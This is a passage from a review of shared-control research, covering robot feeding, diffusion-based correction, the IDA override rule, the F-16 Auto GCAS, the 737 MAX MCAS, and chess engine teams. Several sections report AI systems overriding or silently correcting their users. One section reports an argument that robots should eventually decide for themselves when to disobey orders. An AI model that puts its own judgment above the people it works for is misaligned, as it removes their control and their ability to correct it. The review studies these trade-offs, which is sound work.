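Users succeeded more often and were faster with hindsight optimization than with blending or no help. Eight of the 22 users never had to switch modes. This time the users also ranked it significantly above blending. A fully automatic robot was faster still, but it picked the bite itself, and one person complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

In this study the robot also overrode user actions that were correct. Its camera sometimes misjudged the position of a bite slightly, and when users shifted the fork to compensate, the software kept moving it back to the wrong place. The software had the right goal but relied on the camera's estimate of where it was, so it treated the user's correction as an error. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting such disagreements and reducing the help.

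### Stuck at the wrong bottle

A study with 22 people and one table covers few of the ways a method can fail. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched for failures by computer. Their program varied the positions of two or three bottles and the errors in a simulated user's steering. For each combination of bottle spacing and steering error, it kept the scenario in which the robot took longest, then made small changes to the kept scenarios to find more. In one comparison, with 10,000 simulations each, this search covered 63% of the combinations and random sampling covered 22%.

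Predictably, hindsight optimization often went to the wrong bottle when the bottles were close together and the steering was poor. It also failed even with nearly perfect steering if one bottle stood right behind the other. The robot reached the front bottle on the way to the back one and stayed there, although the simulated user kept steering onwards.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the cost function. To help with the final alignment, the software assigns a lower cost to positions close to an object. As the hand passes the front bottle, that bottle's cost drops and its probability rises sharply. The simulated user also steered more gently when close to the next point on the path, so the robot's own command cancelled the user's. Removing the lower cost near objects solved the problem in the examples they checked. A real user could have freed the arm by pushing as hard as possible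 against the robot's command.

The same search also exposed another way blending can fail, even when each partner's path is safe by itself. If the user steers left around an obstacle and the software steers right, the average of the two commands can go straight into it. Partners who take turns avoid this particular failure because no one averages their commands. However, they can still get stuck at the wrong bottle if the AI moves back to it on every turn.

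Fontaine and Nikolaidis propose making the robot less confident. For example, it could always assign some probability to the user having changed goals, and the zone of lower cost could shrink when objects are close together.

### Correcting towards expert behaviour

All these methods need a list of possible goals, but a pilot landing on rough ground could choose from thousands of places, too many to list. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, the type of program that many image generators use, to correct the user's action without such a list. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from examples until it can turn pure noise into a new example of the same kind.

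Yoneda and colleagues trained the model on actions by expert programs that were heading for many different goals. They hid the goals from the model, so it learned what competent actions look like in each situation but not which goal to choose. During the task, the software takes the user's action $a$ and adds noise:

$$\tilde a=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\;a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the software adds more of it. The model then removes the noise step by step, which moves the action towards something an expert might do. If $\bar\alpha$ is 0.64, for instance, the software scales the user's action to 80% and the noise to 60%. That much noise can hide a small slip in the steering, but usually not whether the user meant to go left or right.

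The forward diffusion ratio $\gamma$ is the number of noise steps applied to the user's action, divided by the number that would erase it completely. At $\gamma=0$, the action goes through unchanged. At $\gamma=1$, it is erased, and the software flies expertly towards a goal chosen without the user's input. In a simple test with one goal on the left and one on the right, the user's goal was the left one. Most attempts reached it with a moderate $\gamma$, but they split evenly between the two goals when $\gamma$ was close to 1.

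The table shows results for simulated pilots landing a spacecraft on a pad whose position only the pilot knew, with $\gamma$ at 0.4.

| Pilot | Success alone | Success with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with random errors | 20.7% | 68.0% |
| Expert who often repeats the last action | 21.3% | 75.0% |
| Expert | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Does nothing | 0% | 27.0% |

In the last row, the software lands on the correct pad about a quarter of the time without any guidance from the pilot, so some of the improvement in the first two rows may come from its own flying. Correction can also hurt a pilot who doesn't need it. In a task that involved pushing a block into one of two zones, correction lowered the expert's success rate from 99.0% to 94.7%, even at a $\gamma$ of 0.2.

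Correction raised the success rate of the 17 people who tried the landing task from 1.8% to 32.4%, though they still crashed or flew out of bounds 61% of the time. Another 14 people steered a real robot arm to put a disc on one of two posts. They succeeded 89% of the time alone and every time with correction, which also reduced the number of steps they took by about 30%. People in both experiments rated the corrected controls more highly than direct control.

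The method assumes that whatever the user wants to do appears among the expert examples. An unusual but sensible action looks like an error, and the software will pull it towards something more ordinary. A lower $\gamma$ preserves more of such actions, but it also leaves more of the user's real mistakes uncorrected. Another approach is to intervene only when the user's action would be bad for every goal the user might have.

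### People who repair a robot's mistakes

By 2026, robots could run on vision-language-action models, which are pretrained models that turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements. The user can name the goal, which removes much of the guesswork, but the models often fail when objects are in unfamiliar places. The human then has to repair the robot's mistakes.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combine a joystick with such a model, called π0.5, without retraining it. The model has full control until the user moves the joystick. They tested three rules for what happens then. In takeover, the user's command replaces the model's completely until the user lets go. Equal blending gives each command a weight of one half. The third rule sets the model's weight by how well the two commands agree:

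$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

$\theta$ is the angle between the commands. The model's weight is over 99% when they point the same way, 50% when they are at a right angle, and below 1% when they point in opposite directions, so a user who directly opposes the robot gets almost full control.

Fourteen people used the system in simulation, and 13 of them also used it on a real arm, to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. Workload is a questionnaire score from 0 to 100.

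| | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Time with human input, real arm | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% | – |
| Joystick alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% | 53.8 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45.4% | 38.5 |
| Weight set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43.0% | 41.2 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44.3% | 36.2 |

On the real arm, every combination did significantly better than the joystick alone and far better than the model. Takeover is close to pure alternating control for the arm's movements, so the study also compares taking turns with blending. Takeover had the highest success rate on the real arm, but Zhou and colleagues tested each combination only against the joystick, so the order among the three is uncertain. Equal blending did badly in simulation, probably because one task required the user to push steadily against the model, and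 equal and opposite commands cancel out.

Once the user has moved the arm past the problem, the model continues from the new camera image, so it doesn't need to detect its own mistake. An AI with a known goal compensates for its partner in the same way.

Skilled operators gain less from the combined systems. In ten simulated tasks, an expert operator succeeded 98.8% of the time with the joystick alone and 92.6% to 97.4% of the time with the combined systems. But with the combined systems, the expert gave input for only 11% to 30% of the steps and finished successful attempts in 11 to 13 seconds instead of 46. A man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robot arms was also somewhat faster with SAPS, but he ranked the joystick alone first and reported a lower workload with it on the real arm.

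*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same π0.5 model, but the robot prompts the user to help. The user speaks an instruction, and the robot moves to the object by itself. When its wrist camera shows that contact is close and the model is about to open or close the gripper, the robot alerts the user on the screen and through the joystick. The user then steers the grasp or release, sharing control of the arm with the model, and the robot carries on alone afterwards.

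Seventeen novices had seven minutes to tidy a table in five steps, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. On average, the robot completed 13.7% of the steps with spoken instructions alone, 91.3% with Assistron, and 96.3% with the joystick alone. Assistron was also slightly slower than the joystick, at 325 seconds compared with 306, but it required less effort. Users were steering or speaking for only 56.5% of the time, and they found the work significantly less demanding, both mentally and physically. However, they trusted the robot less than the joystick and were less likely to feel that it did what they wanted.

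These results differ from those of SAPS mainly because the novices were already good with the joystick. When people succeed only a third of the time alone, a model that is right about some movements can double their success rate. The novices succeeded 96% of the time alone, so a model could save them work but had almost no mistakes to prevent.

Song and colleagues also tried the diffusion method with π0.5, and the robot's movements became erratic. The model generates 32 numbers at each step, but only eight move the robot. The user's command can supply those eight, but filling the other 24 with noise breaks the pattern the model has learned. Assistron treats the command as an imprecise measurement of what the user wants, and steers all 32 numbers towards it while the model generates them. On a drawer task, this cut a typical measure of the arm's acceleration to about a quarter. Assistron still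 assumes that the user's corrections resemble something the model might have done.

### The sense of having acted

When a computer keeps correcting a person's actions, that person may stop feeling responsible for the result. But correction does not always weaken the sense of agency, which is psychologists' term for the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions.

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. In half of the 60 trials, once the dot was heading roughly toward the square, the computer ignored key presses that would have turned it away. No one told the students about this. The dot responded to the keys after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. After each trial, the students rated their control from 1 to 9.

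At the two longer delays, the students were faster with the hidden help and felt more in control, even though the computer ignored many of their commands. At 100 milliseconds, the help changed neither their speed nor their ratings. Wen and colleagues conclude that people judge their control by the result when they can't easily tell what each key press does. If they are right, hidden correction can give people a false idea of their own skill. A student who never sees a wrong key press take effect has little chance to learn that it was wrong.

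Noticeable help tends to have the opposite effect. In Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, 24 people steered a robot arm towards objects while the software had a weight of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% in choosing the direction. The arm moved only when they pushed the joystick. More help improved their performance but reduced their sense of agency. In the feeding study, too, people felt less in control at every step from the plain joystick to full automation.

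A small amount of help may not reduce people's sense of control. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. A tone followed each click, and participants estimated the delay. People usually perceive this delay as shorter when they feel they caused the sound. This effect persisted with mild help but was significantly weaker with medium and strong help.

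The timing of help may also matter. According to *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, drivers in one braking experiment performed better with automatic help that came after a short delay, and felt about as much in control as without help. Perhaps the delay gave them time to start braking themselves. In alternating control, an AI that compensates on its next turn acts after the human's action has taken effect. This could protect the sense of agency better than altering the human's commands before they take effect, but none of these experiments compared the two.

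There is less evidence about learning. *Promoting Motor Variability During Robotic Assistance Enhances Motor Learning of Dynamic Tasks* reports that people training to control a pendulum felt less agency with every kind of robotic help. Those whose sense of agency fell less also tended to improve more by a test soon after training. The sample was small, and the strongest correlations depended on a few people. Their improvement could also have sustained their sense of agency rather than resulted from it, since people who are getting better at a task have good reason to feel in control of it.

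As for vigilance, Javdani and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Gombolay and colleagues in which people were less aware of the situation when the machine assigned the team's goals, though assigning goals is a different kind of help from correcting mistakes. Wen's experiment lasted half an hour on average, while an operator who packs crates all day with a reliable controller has far longer to get used to releasing jars carelessly without breaking them.

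## Overriding the partner's action

Correction by diffusion adjusts every command, including the good ones. An assistant can instead leave most of its partner's actions alone and replace a few completely. It then has to decide which to replace, usually without knowing what the partner wants.

### Replacing an action only when every goal agrees

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a cautious rule for when an AI copilot overrides a human pilot. At each step, the copilot suggests an action, and the software uses it only if it is better than the pilot's action for every goal the pilot might have. Otherwise, the pilot's action goes through. As in alternating control, only one party's action takes effect at each step, but here the software selects whose.

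They call the method Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA). An expert program first learns the task by reinforcement learning, with the goal in view, and so learns what each action is worth for each goal. The copilot is a diffusion model of the kind Yoneda and colleagues used, trained on ten million of the expert's actions. For a list $G$ of possible goals, the copilot's advantage is

$$A(\tilde s,a_c,a_p)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\operatorname{sign}\bigl(Q^{e}(\tilde s,a_c\mid g)-Q^{e}(\tilde s,a_p\mid g)\bigr)$$

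Here $\tilde s$ is the situation without the goal, $a_c$ and $a_p$ are the copilot's and the pilot's actions, and $Q^e$ is the expert's estimate of an action's value. The sign is +1 if the copilot's action is better for that goal and −1 if it is worse. The software overrides the pilot only when $A=1$.

Suppose a spacecraft is above three landing pads, and only the pilot knows which one to land on. The table gives each action's value, out of 100, in two situations. In the first, the pilot is about to tip the craft over and the copilot would level it. In the second, the pilot steers left and the copilot would go straight down.

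| Pilot's pad | Pilot tips the craft | Copilot levels it | Pilot steers left | Copilot goes straight down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 20 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Centre | 25 | 85 | 55 | 90 |
| Right | 15 | 70 | 30 | 60 |

Levelling the craft is better for all three pads, so $A=1$ and the software overrides the pilot. Going straight down is better for two pads but worse for the left one, so $A=(−1+1+1)/3=1/3$ and the craft steers left.

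The pilot may want the right pad but have pushed the joystick the wrong way. The rule doesn't correct this mistake because it doesn't estimate which goal is likely. It also ignores the size of each difference, so one unlikely goal that slightly favours the pilot's action can block an override that would prevent a crash under every other goal. McMahan and colleagues suggest removing unlikely goals from the calculation in future versions.

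### What the guarantee covers

McMahan and colleagues prove two lower bounds on the total reward $J$ that a pilot can expect with IDA:

$$J_{IDA}\ge J_{pilot}-\beta K,\qquad J_{IDA}\ge J_{copilot}-(1-\beta)K$$

$$K=R\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^2 D$$

$\beta$ is a weighted rate of overriding, ranging from 0 to 1, $R$ is the range of possible rewards per step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $D$ measures how much the pilot's and copilot's policies differ. The software almost never overrides a nearly perfect pilot, so $\beta$ is close to 0 and the pair should do at least as well as the pilot alone. If the pilot is very bad, $\beta$ is close to 1 and the pair should do at least as well as the copilot in constant control.

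The bounds give very little information about pilots between these extremes. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, $K$ is 9,801 times $RD$, while the best and worst possible totals are only $100R$ apart. If $D$ is also 1, the bound for the pilot becomes useless once $\beta$ exceeds about 1%.

The proof for very bad pilots also has a gap. It assumes that when the software does not override the pilot, the copilot's action would have been no better under any goal. But the rule implies only that the copilot's action was no better under at least one goal. If a pilot who wants the left pad makes the terrible choice to steer hard right, the software never steps in, because that action is excellent for reaching the right pad. The guarantee holds only for pilots whose actions are bad for every goal.

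The guarantee for good pilots is more robust. If the pilot's real goal is on the list and the expert's values are correct, the rule cannot replace the best action for that goal.

### Landing with IDA

In the Lunar Lander game, McMahan and colleagues put the landing zone in one of nine places and tested the same kinds of simulated pilot as Yoneda and colleagues. Each cell gives the share of successful landings, then the share of crashes, including flights out of bounds.

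| | Expert | Expert with random errors | Expert who often repeats the last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 100% / 0% | 21% / 76% | 61% / 39% |
| Diffusion copilot always active | 93.3% / 0.3% | 75% / 3% | 92% / 0.7% |
| Copilot with a penalty for intervening | 100% / 0% | 58% / 4% | 76% / 8% |
| IDA | 100% / 0% | 83% / 3.3% | 100% / 0% |

The penalty method, from Tan and colleagues, used a simpler copilot than IDA did. When McMahan and colleagues tested their own rule with a similarly simple copilot, it still achieved 83% and 96% with the two flawed pilots. Most of the advantage over the penalty method therefore seems to come from the rule rather than from diffusion.

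Constant correction can make even an expert fail. In a test with a simulated robot arm and targets anywhere in its reach, an expert reached no targets when the copilot was always active, perhaps because the copilot could not infer exactly where the target was. With IDA, the expert reached 18.8 targets a minute, the same as alone, and the pilot with random errors rose from 1.6 to 3.3.

Eight people with no experience of the landing game then made 90 attempts under each condition, without knowing which one they were in.

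| | Landed in the zone | Crashed or left the screen | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

People crashed more often with IDA than with the copilot always active. But the always-active copilot often kept them from landing at all, or they landed in the wrong place.

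Participants rated IDA significantly higher than the active copilot for ease, sense of control, and how much their inputs affected the craft. On the last measure, they rated IDA similarly to flying alone. The overrides came mostly at the start, when a random push disturbs the craft, and near touchdown, so participants probably flew much of the middle themselves. All eight were beginners, so the experiment did not test whether skilled pilots would feel the same.

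### The partner still has to play on

$Q^e$ is the value of an action if the expert takes all later actions. In alternating control, the human may take the next turn, which can make this value badly wrong.

In the example of the sharp and the quiet move, suppose both players share the single goal of winning, and the partner is about to play the quiet move and will also make the team's next move. If an expert played on, the sharp move would win 95% of the time and the quiet one 75%, so IDA's rule would replace the quiet move with the sharp one. But this partner finds the follow-up to the sharp move only 40% of the time, so the override lowers the team's chance of winning from 69% to 56%. It also overrules a partner who may have known their own limits.

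Using team value instead of the expert's value would fix this, but it requires a partner model, and McMahan and colleagues wanted a single rule that works for any pilot. The assumption does less harm in their game because the software can step in again a moment later, at least if the pilot's next action is bad for every landing place. A strong partner can rely on this only if overriding has little downside.

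### What an override costs

Let the AI in the chess example see each of its partner's moves before it takes effect, and let each override cost $c$, measured in chances of winning. The AI plays the sharp move and the partner moves next. The partner finds the follow-up 40% of the time, and otherwise the AI plays it in the partner's place. The sharp move is then worth $0.95-0.6c$, and the quiet move is still worth 0.69 without an override. The sharp move is better when

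$$0.95-0.6c>0.69,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad c<\frac{0.26}{0.6}\approx 0.43$$

If $c$ is 0.05, the sharp move is worth 92%, or 23 points more than the quiet one. A low $c$ therefore removes the reason to adapt, because the AI no longer has to leave positions that its partner can handle. The partner's choices also stop mattering, since the only moves of theirs that reach the board are those the AI would have played anyway.

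For a partner who finds the follow-up with probability $q$, the threshold is $(0.30-0.10q)/(1-q)$. It falls to 0.32 for a partner who finds it 10% of the time and rises to 0.60 for one who finds it 60% of the time. The total loss from overriding is greater with a weak partner because the AI has to override more often.

When $c$ is between 0.43 and 0.65, the AI should play the quiet move. But if it has already played the sharp move and the partner misses the follow-up, an override is still worthwhile, because it raises the team's chances from 30% to 95%. An AI that judges each override separately, and ignores future overrides when choosing its own moves, will keep putting its partner in positions where the AI has to step in.

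Part of $c$ is lost trust. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that F-16 pilots can switch off the software that pulls their aircraft away from the ground, so it protects only pilots who accept it. Suppose an AI's help raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points in each of the next 50 games, for an expected ten extra wins. If an override has a 2% chance of making the partner switch the AI off, the expected loss is 0.2 wins. At 5%, the expected loss is 0.5 wins, and the quiet move is better.

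Overriding also gives the AI less information about the partner's goal. The AI records the action the partner attempted, but not what they would have done next. If the crate controller stops the operator from tilting a jar to make room for a tall bottle, it never records the bottle going in, so it may keep treating the tilt as a mistake.

The AI can also be wrong about the move itself. If one override in five replaces a good move with a losing one, this adds $0.2\times 0.65=0.13$ to $c$. This average is only useful if the mistakes are scattered. If the AI has misunderstood what its partner wants, it can make the same mistake on every turn.

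Tan and colleagues include a term like $c$ in training as a penalty on intervention. McMahan and colleagues object that intervention is not bad in itself and that only unnecessary intervention should be penalized. IDA has no $c$ and guards against wrong overrides by intervening only when doing so is better under every goal, but it does not account for lost trust or lost information.

### When disobedience helps

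Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse an AI that learns what a person wants from that person's imperfect orders. At each step, the human gives an order and the robot decides whether to follow it. The human knows how much each feature of the result matters, but the robot does not. The human also makes mistakes, and gives order $o$ with a probability proportional to

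$$e^{Q(o;\theta)/\beta}$$

$\theta$ is the set of weights the human puts on the features, and $Q(o;\theta)$ is the value of order $o$ under those weights. This $\beta$ measures how erratic the human is. When it is near 0, the human almost always gives the best order, and when it is very high, the orders are practically random.

The robot estimates $\theta$ from all the orders so far, then takes the best action according to that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that, if its model of the human is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. Obeying is one of the options it compares, so choosing the best option given the evidence cannot lower the expected result. Always obeying is optimal only if the human never gives a suboptimal order.

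For example, suppose an operator tells the robot to put the fragile jars on top in nineteen crates, then at the bottom in the twentieth. The last order is probably a slip, and the robot can do better by ignoring it. In the long run, the robot gains more from disobeying an erratic human than from disobeying a careful one. But it takes longer to reach that gain, because it learns less from erratic orders about what the human wants.

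Now suppose the twentieth crate will travel upside down. The operator's order was right, but the robot's model has no feature for a crate's orientation, so the robot confidently ignores the order. More orders about upside-down crates won't fix this, because the robot can only interpret them using features that leave out orientation.

Milli and colleagues simulated this problem with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered. Robots whose models lacked some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be but still did better than blindly obedient ones. It is therefore safer to include a feature in the model when unsure whether it matters to the human.

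They also propose a way to check whether the robot's model is missing a feature. A robot that uses the weights most likely to have produced the human's orders will follow a first order if any weights could justify it. So the robot obeys for a trial period and tests how often it would have followed each order if that order had been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, a trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

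Inferring preferences and applying IDA's rule can lead to different actions under the same model. Suppose a car can go slowly, at medium speed or fast, and the model assumes that a passenger either likes speed or dislikes it. Medium speed is never the best choice in this model, so a robot that infers preferences will not carry out an order for it. IDA's rule would allow the order, because neither alternative is better for both kinds of passenger. A passenger who prefers medium speed would be much better off with IDA.

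In the main analysis, the robot's action does not affect the next situation. A packing task is harder because a wrongly placed jar stays in the crate and changes what both partners can do next. The simulated humans also kept giving orders the same way no matter how often the robot ignored them, which real people may not do. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

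### Two systems that take the controls

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) and the Boeing 737 MAX's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) both follow fixed rules and learn nothing about the pilot. Auto GCAS has saved pilots from crashes, while MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes the F-16 system. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It compares that path with the highest ground ahead, using the aircraft's navigation data and a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path touches the ground, the software flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. An early version used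 a radar altimeter, which measured only the height above the ground directly below, so it could not detect a hill ahead.

A pilot's plan almost never includes hitting the ground, so this trigger comes close to meeting IDA's condition that every goal agrees. The timing also protects the pilot's plan. Lyons and colleagues report that test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers used these flights to determine how late the software had to act so that pilots wouldn't consider it a nuisance.

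The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. If preventing a collision could harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, the system stays inactive. Separate monitors check whether its components are working well enough for a safe recovery.

Pilots insisted on having the final say, so the test team at first let them override the recovery completely. Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, says in an account from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, that the team changed this because steering against the recovery for just 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The final version ignores the pilot's attempts to roll or turn during a recovery, but the pilot can still pull up harder or cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick.

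Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same numbers in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). These counts come from organizations that developed the system and do not include unnecessary recoveries. The NEWSru.co.il article also reports that Israel will install the system on its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two types of aircraft.

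MCAS was added to the 737 MAX because its engines, which were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too large while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. It acted alongside the pilots' inputs, so strictly it was a form of shared control, but it could overpower them.

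The original MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, according to the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators. MCAS therefore kept pushing the aircraft's nose down unnecessarily.

The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on their control columns, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times. Two other switches would have stopped MCAS for good by cutting electric power to the stabilizer. The crew did not use them, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

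The crew of the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019 did use those switches. They then had to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, which was too hard to turn at the speed they were flying. Electric power came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's safety assessment had assumed pilots would quickly recognize and counter a false activation of MCAS. Boeing had not tested this assumption with all the other alarms that a faulty angle sensor sets off. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up with the column.

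The aircraft differ most in what happens when the software is wrong. Auto GCAS shuts itself off if its monitors find a fault, and a recovery is a single manoeuvre that pilots know from their own training. The original MCAS had no such check and depended on the pilots to correct it. A single broken sensor also made it activate wrongly again and again. False activations would have looked rare across all flights, but on a flight with a broken sensor, every activation was false.

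### Advising and asking first

An AI can also point out a mistake and leave the decision to its partner. In the model of Shekhar and colleagues, the human can reject either advice or a request for authorization and do what they would have done anyway. If the human accepts advice, they carry it out themselves, but if they authorize an action, the machine carries it out. This difference matters when one of them is better at executing a plan than at choosing it.

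Their example is a choice between three bridges. The human cares mostly about immediate rewards and, left alone, picks a safe bridge worth 16.6. The robot alone picks one worth about 120. The remaining bridge leads to the largest reward but costs 40 for the robot to cross and only 15 for the human. If the human crosses it on the robot's advice, the result is worth about 132. With a probability $\rho$ that the human accepts, advice is worth

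$$132\rho+16.6(1-\rho)$$

This is higher than 120 when $\rho$ is at least 0.90. Shekhar and colleagues discount later rewards much more steeply when the human rejects the advice than when the human accepts it. Using the robot's discount factor in both cases lowers the threshold only slightly, to 0.89.

The best advice can also depend on how attentive the partner is. In a simulated version with a grid of routes, the human's chance of accepting a move towards one of the bridges rose from 47% at very low attention to 86% at very high attention. When attention was low, the robot did better by recommending a different direction, so it had to adapt its advice as a senior engine adapts its moves.

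Suppose the AI can suggest the follow-up to either the sharp or the quiet move, and a partner who would have missed it accepts the suggestion with probability $\rho$. The sharp move then wins with probability $0.56+0.39\rho$ and the quiet one with probability $0.69+0.06\rho$. The sharp move is better if the partner accepts more than about 39% of the time. If they accept 80% of the time, replacing their moves is better than advising them only when the penalty for an override is less than 0.13.

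Advice only helps a partner who can respond in time. Earlier F-16 systems only warned the pilot. According to Griffin and colleagues, the warnings had to come early enough for the pilot to react, so many were false, and pilots learned to ignore them. They add that other pilots missed warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the aircraft pulled up by itself.

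Asking for authorization takes time too, but a coding agent usually has that time. It can show the programmer the line it wants to replace and wait for an answer. The programmer may refuse and explain that another program depends on that line. If the agent had overridden the programmer, it would not have found this out until the other program broke.

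## Deciding who acts next

When a coding agent asks before replacing a line, it already has control. Someone or something first had to decide that the agent should act at that point. In team chess, a coin toss decides who moves. If a person or program chooses instead, the formula for team value no longer averages over who might act next but takes the better option:

$$V_{team}(s)=\max_i\sum_b\pi_i(b\mid s)\,Q_{team}(s,b)$$

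In the sharp-or-quiet example, the AI could play the sharp move and keep the next turn for itself, which wins 95% of the time. With this freedom, a team can do at least as well as with any coin toss or fixed order. But the formula includes no penalty for switching, and it requires whoever allocates the turns to know how both members will play.

### A manager for two chess engines

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, studied a chess team in which switching between members carried no penalty, but a manager program had to work out which member to rely on. The members were the human-like engine Maia, rated 1900, and a version of the self-taught engine Leela of about the same strength. Neither searched ahead. If both engines proposed the same move, the team played it; otherwise the manager chose between the two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against a weak version of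 Stockfish.

| Who chooses the moves | Win share |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Team with an expert manager | 48–50% |
| Team with a manager trained on game results | 54% |
| Team with an approximate oracle | 80% |

All of the managed teams did better than either member alone. Choosing at random between the two engines' moves gave a score between the engines' own scores, so the gain came from the managers' choices, not from mixing two styles.

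The expert manager was a stronger version of Stockfish, which rated both proposed moves and picked the one it rated higher. Shoresh and Loewenstein increased its search depth from 1 half-move to 15. At 15, it would have scored 94% playing the games itself, but the team never scored more than 50% with it as manager.

A stronger expert barely helps because it rates each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. On later turns, however, it can only choose between the moves that Maia and Leela propose, which may not include the follow-up its rating depended on. Shoresh and Loewenstein compare this to the curse of knowledge, the tendency of experts to overestimate what others know.

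The trained manager started without any knowledge of chess. Whenever the engines disagreed in a training game, the program played the game out twice, once from each engine's move, with the current manager making the later choices. The next version of the manager learned from the results, so its training data measured team value, including the effects of mistakes that Maia and Leela would make later. The manager saw only the position, not the proposed moves, so its task was closer to allocating turns than the expert's task of choosing between two finished moves.

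What this manager learned is hard to turn into advice for a person. When it preferred Maia, the team was ahead by an average of 5.5 points of material (a pawn counts as one point), compared with 1.0 when it preferred Leela. But no single feature of the position explained much of its behaviour. A second network given only such features, including material and the number of legal moves, still reached 47%. A simple weighted sum of the features always chose the same engine.

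Before each choice, the approximate oracle simulated the rest of the game after each of the two moves, with the better engine playing all the team's later moves, and picked the move that led to the better result. This required knowing exactly how the opponent would reply. If the engines always repeat their choices, an oracle that finds one winning continuation can follow it to the end. Some of the 80% score therefore probably comes from predicting the opponent, which no manager could do as well in a real game. Shoresh and Loewenstein regard the score as a lower bound on what a full oracle could achieve, because theirs examined only one continuation per move.

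### When one player is much stronger

The managers' advantage disappeared as the gap in strength between the two players widened. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same and paired it with three increasingly strong versions of Leela. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so Leela alone always scored about 50%. With the smallest gap, both managers still did better than Leela alone, and the expert now did better than the trained manager. With the two larger gaps, neither manager did better than Leela alone.

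The oracle still achieved considerable gains in the most unequal team, although it rarely chose Maia's move. This suggests that the weaker player helps mainly in a few important positions, which are hard to find. Suppose Maia's move is better in 2 of 100 disagreements, and choosing it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning each time. A manager that finds both positions but also wrongly chooses Maia's move five times, losing 5 points each time, leaves the team worse off than always choosing Leela's would.

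A person working with a much stronger AI is in the same position as Maia in the unequal teams. The person may have something to add, but giving them the turn at the wrong moments can lose more than their good moves gain. Real people might do better than Maia because they can explain why they want the turn. Shoresh and Loewenstein did not test human players, and they trained each manager for one pair of engines and one opponent.

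### Learning when to switch

People pay a price for switching that engines don't, because they have to stop what they were doing and work out what is going on. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, include this price in the total cost of a drive that a human and a machine share:

$$C=\sum_t\,(h_t+k_t+w_t)$$

At each step $t$, $h_t$ is the harm done by the driver's action, such as hitting a stone. The term $k_t$ is the cost of having that driver in control, and $w_t$ is the cost of switching if the other driver was in control at the previous step.

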